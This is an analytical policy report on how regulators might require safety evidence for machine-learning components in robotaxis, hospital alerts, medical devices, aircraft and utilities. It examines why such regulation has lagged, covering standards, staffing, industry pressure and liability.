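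The committee wants planning and oversight for groups that deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems, and one of its models is the institutional review board. Such a board must approve most US government-funded research on people before it starts and reviews it again as it changes. The researchers must also complete training.

This would suit a hospital that builds its own sepsis model, since many hospitals already have a review board. It fits robotaxis less well, because review boards rely heavily on informed consent, which pedestrians have not given. Many boards also belong to the institution whose research they review. The committee does not say who would appoint the new boards or whether they could stop a deployment.

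### Driving tests and simulations

The committee also suggests the equivalent of a driving test, in which a car demonstrates set skills to a qualified observer in different light and weather. UN Regulation 157 already does something similar for systems that keep a car in its lane. No test track can reproduce every situation, so makers would run most tests on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the car and its surroundings. Track tests would then check the simulation against the real car. For example, if reflections make a real radar detect objects that aren't there, the simulated radar should detect them too.

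Experts would regularly revise and randomise the scenarios so that makers could not design a car to pass a known set of tests. By the 3/p rule, a car that passes 300 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure has shown that it fails fewer than one in 100 scenarios of that kind. This is far from proof that the car is safe on the road, but it is a useful minimum. A stopped school bus would be an obvious scenario to include, and a retest after Waymo's software update might have revealed within days a problem that NHTSA took months to question.

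### Reporting near misses

Under the committee's plan, makers would have to report crashes and near misses in which a system misread its surroundings. An independent, publicly funded body would analyse the causes and publish safety results, much as the government publishes crash-test ratings. Makers would then have to correct the systems already in use. Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes would probably count as near misses.

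The committee's model is civil aviation, where pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. But collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them, so a new body for machine learning would need the power to require action on its findings. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that helicopters and planes had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times since late 2021. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, published in November 2026, reports that the FAA and the army had not adequately dealt with long-standing weaknesses and that some of the hazards remain.

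It would also need companies to be candid. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a frank report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Aviation partly solves this problem by removing names from reports. That protects one pilot among thousands, but the country's largest robotaxi company would still be easy to identify. Legal protection for the reports might work better, as long as it did not also keep the underlying facts from victims.

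### Monitoring, standards and training

The committee wants built-in monitors and periodic audits to check each system after deployment. It also wants makers to disclose where their training data came from.

Standards bodies would have to align general AI standards with those for each sector. Otherwise, a factory robot maker could follow one standard on data quality and another on integrity levels, and still not know how data quality counts towards an integrity level. The committee expects TS 22440, the draft on AI in functional safety, to provide much of the common basis.

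The last proposal is to train machine learning researchers and safety engineers together, through graduate courses and joint conferences, and to give regulators more expertise. In Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning researchers usually care about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Pappas adds that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate, whereas machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. An engineer trained in only one field could easily misjudge evidence from the other.

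### The research agenda

Chapter 4 lists ten research gaps. The table groups them by problem and adds novelty as another problem, which the National Academies treat mostly as open questions.

| Problem | What researchers would develop | What it would add to a safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying requirements | Tools for deciding what data a component needs and how they should vary | A specification to check the data against |
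| Benchmarks | Public data sets divided into scenarios, with the severity of harm in each | Results for the dangerous cases as well as the average |
| Changing conditions | Learning methods that stay accurate or adapt | Reasons to trust the model when conditions shift |
| Shortcuts | Practical ways to find what a model's output depends on | Evidence that it recognises the pedestrian and not the background |
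| Uncertainty | General ways to express and calibrate uncertainty | A justified point at which to slow down or hand over |
| Novelty | Ways to estimate what the training data lack | An estimate of how often the system will meet something new |
| Verification | Proofs for larger networks and for changes such as weather | Guarantees about inputs nobody tested |
| Evaluation | Tests and measures for the whole system throughout its life | A link between the model's errors and the risk to people |

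Under the new benchmarks, unlike today's, a model would have to keep risk (probability times harm) below a limit across a range of possible mixes of scenarios.

| Pedestrians missed per 10,000 | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| In daylight | 1 | 4 |
| At night | 40 | 10 |
| Overall, if 5 per cent are met at night | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Overall, if 30 per cent are met at night | 12.7 | 5.8 |

Detector A would score better on an ordinary benchmark with few night scenes. But if the limit were six misses per 10,000 on each mix, only detector B would pass.

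Researchers have a good method for expressing uncertainty in simple cases. Instead of one label, a classifier can give a set of labels that contains the right one 99 per cent of the time, with longer sets for harder images. No general method exists for complicated predictions, such as the paths of every cyclist and car at a junction. Calibration is easier for driving than for medicine, because a cyclist's actual path is known within seconds, while it may take months to find out whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour.

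New types of object are harder to account for. Statisticians can estimate how often they will appear from the number of types seen only once so far. If 20 of 100,000 recorded objects are the only examples of their type, about one in 5,000 future objects will be of a new type. But this estimate assumes that the mix of objects stays the same, so it fails when, for example, a company starts selling a new kind of scooter.

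The committee also distinguishes between reliability in expected conditions, robustness to slight changes, and resilience when something unexpected happens. Researchers have largely neglected resilience. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) gives an example from December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street. Each car may have been cautious, but together they blocked traffic, which testing one car's vision would not have predicted.

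Chapter 4 does not rank the gaps or estimate the cost of filling them, which makes it less useful to a funding agency.

### Whether makers can show safety in advance

The committee's main proposal is in tension with the National Academies' finding, mentioned at the start of the report, that no one can check certain assumptions about novelty before deployment. A maker therefore cannot fully prove that a system is safe before it is used.

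The limits of testing are also a problem, one that predates modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that testing ordinary life-critical software to the required failure rates would take impractically long. For driverless cars, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes methods that combine mileage with earlier evidence and take the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both. These methods make a safety argument less likely to overstate the evidence, but software updates can still undermine it.

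The proposal is feasible if regulators read "broad use" literally and let makers start small. Suppose a company plans to drive 200 million miles a year in cities where human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, or 800 over that distance. If its cars have 82 per cent fewer, as Waymo reports for its own, delaying their release by a year means about 650 extra injury crashes. If they have twice as many as human drivers, releasing them immediately adds 800 a year.

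A trial of 5 million miles would usually distinguish the two cases. Human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes, the good cars about four and the bad ones about 40. With a fleet one-twentieth of the planned size, the trial would take six months. It would provide almost no evidence about deaths or rare situations, so monitoring would have to continue, and the regulator would need the power to shrink the fleet again. But the objection that requiring evidence in advance would keep safer cars off the road for years applies mainly to a regulator that demands certainty or forbids limited use.

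### Who would pay for the independent body

The committee wants public money for the body but gives no figure. For comparison, the NTSB has roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million a year, and it investigates only some accidents. Near misses are far more common than accidents. The committee also seems to want a separate body for each field, which would multiply the cost.

Staffing could be harder than funding. The body would need people who understand both machine learning and safety engineering, and the committee itself complains that few do. Companies can usually pay these people more than a government can. A fee on makers, like those that help fund the FDA's device reviews, would be easier to get than new public money, but it would weaken the independence the committee wants. Starting with robotaxis would be sensible, because few companies run them and those companies already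 record what their cars do.

### Responses so far

The most detailed response is from Carchidi, who agrees that current machine learning cannot meet safety-critical standards. Carchidi wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules or knowledge. Carchidi also wants NIST to convene working groups on how to evaluate such systems, and the National Science Foundation to spend $80 million to $100 million on a dedicated institute.

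This goes well beyond the committee's position. The National Academies want a broad national programme on "embodied AI" (AI that acts in the physical world) and warn that neuro-symbolic models work mainly in simulations and struggle with unfamiliar tasks. A reviewer could trace explicit rules more easily, but a system is still dangerous if it misidentifies an object and then applies the right rule for what it thinks it has seen. Committing most of the money to one approach therefore looks premature.

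Otherwise the report has had little visible effect. Lab Manager, a trade publication, drew lessons from it for laboratories. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) does not mention it among the Academies' recent work on AI. No federal agency or congressional committee appears to have announced a follow-up.

Some federal work has moved in a similar direction for other reasons. Hoefer describes voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published in October 2026 for handling incidents and near misses, including channels for reporting them. The practices cover advanced AI agents during training and evaluation, but not cars or medical devices. Even for those agents, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that existing rules do not reliably lead to reports or independent investigations.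 In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case, which would put part of the committee's main proposal into law, though there is no sign that the bill's sponsors took the idea from the report.

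## Why regulation has lagged: explanations tested against the cases

Aviation already requires evidence before use, as the National Academies want, but several other sectors do not. The table compares the cases in which someone has built or used a learned component. AMLAS and the Academies' report have no row because they propose ways to fill the gaps in the last column.

| Case | In use | Evidence required first | Who checks afterwards | Still missing |
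|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alert | Since 2018 | None | Hospitals that choose to test it | Enforcement of premarket review |
| US medical devices | More than 1,500 authorised by September 2026 | Usually equivalence to an earlier device | The maker and the FDA | An accepted test for generative devices |
| US driverless cars | Public robotaxi rides since 2020 | None federally; a permit in some states | NHTSA and some states | A federal test of driving |
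| US power and water | Mostly forecasting; boiler control at one coal plant in the 2000s | None specific to AI | Nobody checks the model itself | A binding rule on learned components |
| Nuclear plants | Document search at one US plant since 2024 | A justification for anything that could affect safety | Nuclear regulators | Nuclear standards for AI |
| Aircraft | No certified safety-critical use | Approval of the design | EASA and the FAA | The industry standard ED-324 and binding EASA rules |
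| ACAS Xu networks | Research only | Approval, as for other aircraft software | Nobody yet | The same as for aircraft |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Many systems already in use | Product law where it applies; AI Act duties from December 2027 | National authorities | Most of the harmonised standards |

### Three meanings of lag

Regulation can lag in three ways. There may be no rule, so nobody has to show that a learned component is safe. There may be a rule but no usable standard, so a company knows it must provide evidence but not how much is enough. Or there may be a rule that the regulator enforces too late or not at all.

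US power and water companies have no rule on machine learning, and no federal rule covers how well a driverless car drives. Aviation, nuclear plants, generative medical devices and the EU's high-risk systems have rules but no usable standards. The same is true of ACAS Xu networks, although their makers have an advantage over most because the lookup table that the networks approximate is a complete specification.

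Epic's alert is a case of weak enforcement. Since 2022, the FDA has interpreted the law as requiring review of such software, but it has not required review of this product. Enforcement is also a problem for driverless cars, where NHTSA took eleven months to question whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked.

Regulation of ordinary devices that read scans hardly lags in any of these senses. There is a rule, a route to market and a regulator that uses both, but the rule often requires little evidence.

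### Two theories of why rules come late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma in a 1980 book. A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design was still easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

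Epic's alert fits the dilemma well. Changing it would have been easiest in 2018, but the Michigan test that revealed its weakness came out in 2021, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Driverless cars so far fit only the first half of it. Their failures were hard to predict, but Waymo can update its whole fleet within weeks, and California took the cars off its freeways with one order. Such changes may become harder if millions of people depend on robotaxis to get to work.

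Collingridge also proposed remedies, such as keeping other options open and choosing systems that tolerate errors. Backing up a neural network with a conventional relay does both, because a utility can switch the network off without losing protection.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the other theory the pacing problem. He defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives a fuller version, in which legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. Lawmakers also tend to write laws as though knowledge will not change. The US Congress, for example, tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard in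 the same law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard.

ED-324 will have taken about seven years if it meets its current target. A company that updated its driving software every nine weeks would release about 40 versions in that time.

The two theories imply different remedies. If rules are late because the knowledge they require is late, more research will help more than faster committees. The reverse is true if institutions are slow even when the knowledge exists. Some of the cases fit the first theory and others the second, which is easier to see when each possible cause is examined separately.

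### Not knowing what evidence would be enough

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from aviation. The experts on the ED-324 committee could not agree on guidance for learned components in the two most critical classes of software. Nuclear regulators have a similar gap, and so does the FDA for devices that use generative AI.

NHTSA is also still working out how to test automated driving. In March, it told Congress that it was developing ways to evaluate how automated systems detect and respond to their surroundings, including tests that mix virtual objects with real ones (NHTSA, 2026). It was only then finishing its introductory research on the AI techniques these systems use. Industry standards don't settle the question either. ISO 21448 calls for developers to argue that few unknown dangerous situations remain, but *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out that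 the standard doesn't explain how to set a numerical limit on the risk.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how much risk to accept. Burton and McDermid note that companies, regulators and the public may define tolerable risk differently. No experiment can establish how many deaths per 100 million miles a country should accept from driverless cars. Britain partly made that choice when it adopted the careful and competent human driver as its benchmark.

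Several cases contradict the explanation that regulation lagged because knowledge was missing. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's alert with stored patient records and an independent definition of sepsis, and a regulator could have asked for the same test in 2018. Any driving examiner knows what a car should do when a school bus has its stop arm out. The Swedish mammography trial shows that even a very demanding study is possible when a device has one narrow task. Missing knowledge is a good explanation for why no automatic landing system that uses a neural network has been certified, but it doesn't explain well why basic checks are lacking elsewhere.

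### Slow committees

The EU AI Act is the clearest case of slow standards, since the official reason for postponing its duties for high-risk systems was that the standards were late. Another case is IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010.

Committees are slow partly because competitors and countries have to agree. The National Academies find that standards are usually quicker to update than regulations but that neither is fast, especially when countries try to align their rules. In Europe, lawmakers added to the delay by requesting standards before they had finished writing the law that the standards were meant to support.

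Standards for the easier subjects are coming first, which suggests that procedure causes only part of the delay. The European bodies finished their standard on quality management before the ones on data or accuracy, and ED-324 covers the less critical classes of software first. If meetings and ballots caused most of the delay, standards for easy and hard subjects should be about equally late.

The case of US driverless cars contradicts the explanation. The standards for these cars have gaps, but a federal regulator could already require a company to follow UL 4600 and submit the resulting safety case. Standards can also be written quickly when the problem is well defined. For example, grid regulators drafted binding rules for data centres in 28 months.

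### Laws that learned software slips past

Self-driving software falls into a gap between the 1966 federal law on vehicles and the state laws on drivers. The power grid's cybersecurity standards have a similar gap, since they do not always cover a supplier's update to a model.

Old laws are often broad enough to cover new technology. NHTSA plans to use its existing powers to write tests of driving competence, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous cars behave. NHTSA scheduled the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026. The one real legal constraint is that a vehicle standard must be practicable and objective. A stopping distance easily meets that condition, but a test of whether a car copes sensibly with a confused traffic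 officer does not. In this case, the difficulty of measuring good driving matters more than the age of the law.

Newer laws are not necessarily better. In 2016, Congress created the exemption that helped Epic's alert avoid review, only two years before the product came out. The EU wrote its AI Act with learned software in mind, yet the Commission's draft examples classify one of two very similar power-grid tools as high-risk and not the other. British nuclear licensing is far older but copes better because it sets goals and doesn't depend on a list of technologies.

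### Staff, data and access

NHTSA's staff fell by 30 per cent, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Congress then gave the agency $23 million less for the year than the administration had requested, even though that request was already a cut. Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* reports that the 2025 firings included three of the seven people who oversaw the safety of automated vehicles. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had cut no safety-critical staff, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025).

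The gap existed before these cuts, so they can't explain it, but NHTSA was already slow to make rules. *Traffic Safety* (2022), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the agency had completed only six of 22 rules that Congress had ordered in 2012 and 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* reports that it had completed 38 of 57 rules required by three transport laws by December 2024. The two counts cover different sets of rules, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of the agency's progress.

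Money does seem to help. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) partly credits extra funding from a 2021 law for the 37 final rules the agency completed in three years. But none of the 37 set a test of driving competence, even though the agency was then at its largest. One reason may be each administration's priorities, which officials and outside experts cited among the causes of delay when auditors interviewed them.

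The FDA lost about 21 per cent of its staff between September 2024 and January 2026, MedTech Dive reports. Its device centre had 2,260 employees in 2024 and reportedly lost about 22 per cent of them, while submissions rose from 20,727 to 21,780. That gives a rough measure of the workload:

2024: 20,727 ÷ 2,260 ≈ 9.2 submissions per employee

2025: 21,780 ÷ (2,260 × 0.78) ≈ 12.4 submissions per employee

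The workload per person therefore rose by about a third. Yet the centre expected to meet its review-time targets, and it authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, which the FDA calls one of its highest annual totals. An agreement with the industry ties part of the centre's funding to such targets, so its managers have good reason to keep meeting them.

The damage may be in work that is harder to count. Healthcare Dive reported that the firings of February 2025 fell heavily on AI specialists. One of them estimated that about half of their division had gone. The agency called many of the fired employees back. One company received advice on how to analyse its AI's performance, then found a year later that the agency had changed its expectations. New reviewers take two to three years to train, so a shortage of AI expertise could last long after the hiring freeze ends.

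Lack of data is a separate problem from lack of staff. Twice as many investigators would still have had difficulty detecting that Cruise had left the dragging out of its reports, because the company held the video. No public register shows where US utilities use learned controllers.

Regulators' limited capacity cannot fully explain the delay in aviation. The FAA lost less than 5 per cent of its staff in the same round of cuts, and it works with manufacturers from early in a design, but it still lacks an agreed standard for machine-learning components.

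### Industry pressure and competition

In February 2025, a government advisory group led by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, cut staff at NHTSA while the agency was investigating Tesla's cars. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology, and that Tesla had criticised the order requiring crash reports. NHTSA later simplified that order.

Musk had a plain conflict of interest, but that doesn't prove he aimed the cuts at the people investigating Tesla. The federal highway and public transport agencies also lost more than a quarter of their staff, and the FDA lost nearly as large a share. According to Techdirt, NHTSA has since opened an investigation into whether Tesla put its Cybercab robotaxis on the road in Austin without a required exemption. An agency under Tesla's control would be unlikely to open such an investigation.

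Lobbying is easier to see in public comments, but comments alone do not show how much influence a company had. Device companies and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have objected to some of the FDA's ideas. The federal health IT office dropped its model cards even though most commenters wanted to keep them.

Companies do not always want fewer rules. Robotaxi firms would gain from a single federal standard replacing differing state laws, and the government classes NHTSA's planned work on driving competence as deregulatory. European manufacturers wanted harmonised standards to help them plan their studies. Such pressure from industry affects the content of rules more than their timing.

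Competition between jurisdictions can also weaken rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no permit. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them, and in March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. But California's stricter system did not drive the industry away, as two of the five areas where Waymo offered freeway rides were in California.

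Competition between countries may now matter more. A House committee that asked NHTSA for regular reports on its automated-vehicle rules said the US should not "cede leadership to global competitors" and named China. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says NHTSA is working to remove obstacles to deployment, while the path to a comprehensive federal framework remains uncertain. This supports the view that federal policy has put deployment ahead of new safety tests, whether or not companies asked for that.

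### The case for waiting

Some lawyers think a delay in writing new rules is often beneficial. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that general law on injury, contract and fraud already covers new technologies. On this view, early rules fix today's designs in place and favour large companies that can afford to comply. Agencies also find formal rulemaking so burdensome that they seldom update old rules and turn to informal guidance instead.

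A detailed safety rule can keep useful technology off the market, as happened with headlights in the US. Adaptive headlights dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. The American lighting standard was written for separate high and low beams, so carmakers could not sell adaptive headlights there. In 2013 Toyota asked NHTSA to change the standard, and the agency did so in 2022, years after European drivers had the technology. A detailed rule on driverless cars could have the same effect if it required a particular kind of sensor. The old entry on AI in IEC 61508 may already have discouraged some useful safety functions.

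Dickinson's history is less persuasive for safety-critical systems. Much of it concerns printing, novels, comics and video games, where the feared harm was mostly to morals or public order. The argument about liability has a more specific weakness, which is that an injured person has to know what caused the injury. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $2 million and would prevent one death, for which a court would award $10 million. If the family always finds out and wins, the safeguard pays for itself. If families in that position win only one time in ten, the company expects to save

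$10 million × 0.1 = $1 million

and is better off without the safeguard. A missed tumour is much closer to the second situation than a car crash is. Liability also does little about near misses. Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, so the construction workers they endangered would have had little to sue over.

Marchant takes a middle position in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Soft law means guidelines, private standards and codes that set expectations but are not directly enforceable. It can be changed faster than a statute and can be enforced indirectly. For example, a court may hold a company liable for ignoring an established practice, or an insurer may refuse to cover the company. UL 4600 could gain force this way if an injured passenger's lawyers asked why a robotaxi company had not followed it. But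 Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

Regulators can also make up for a late start over time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests Collingridge's dilemma against about 40 years of experience and finds it less hopeless than it sounds. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they required cleaner ones, but they did catch up. The article counts this as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible, which rules out deaths.

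Delaying regulation makes most sense when the delay produces evidence. Robotaxi companies must report their crashes, so regulators learn more with each year of driving. But hospitals used Epic's alert for about three years before an outside team published a large test of it, and US utilities can run learned controllers for decades without making anything public about them. A regulator needs to know very little about neural networks to ask what went wrong, so it can require reports immediately even if it postpones a full safety standard.

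### Why aircraft wait and cars do not

Aviation regulators and NHTSA have much the same technical problem. Neither has an accepted way to show that a camera and a neural network will work in every condition they encounter. The law keeps an airliner on the ground until a regulator approves its design, so in aviation this uncertainty delays the product. For cars it delays the rule instead, because the law allows a car that meets the equipment standards on the road in the meantime.

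This also changes which companies have a reason to help solve the problem. Daedalean could not sell PilotEye for civil aircraft without a certificate, so it helped EASA work out what evidence would count. A US robotaxi company can collect fares while NHTSA does its research, and it might lose business under a stricter test. It still has reasons to invest in safety, including its reputation and what happened to Cruise, but it gains less than Daedalean did from helping a regulator design a test.

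Some of the difference is reasonable. Commercial flying is already so safe that a learned component can prevent few deaths, while about 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, so delaying a safer car leads to more deaths than delaying a safer airliner. This argument does not apply to small aircraft, whose accident rate is far higher than the airlines', yet PilotEye has to wait for approval like any other certified equipment.

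*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the safety records of aviation and nuclear power partly to layers of backup and partly to the small number of competent organisations that run the systems, which makes them easier to monitor. The car industry of 1966, by contrast, sold millions of vehicles to drivers whom no manufacturer could supervise. Robotaxi companies are much more like airlines because they are few, own their fleets, and record what every car does. A federal regulator could therefore examine each company's safety case before it expanded, without having to approve every new car sold.
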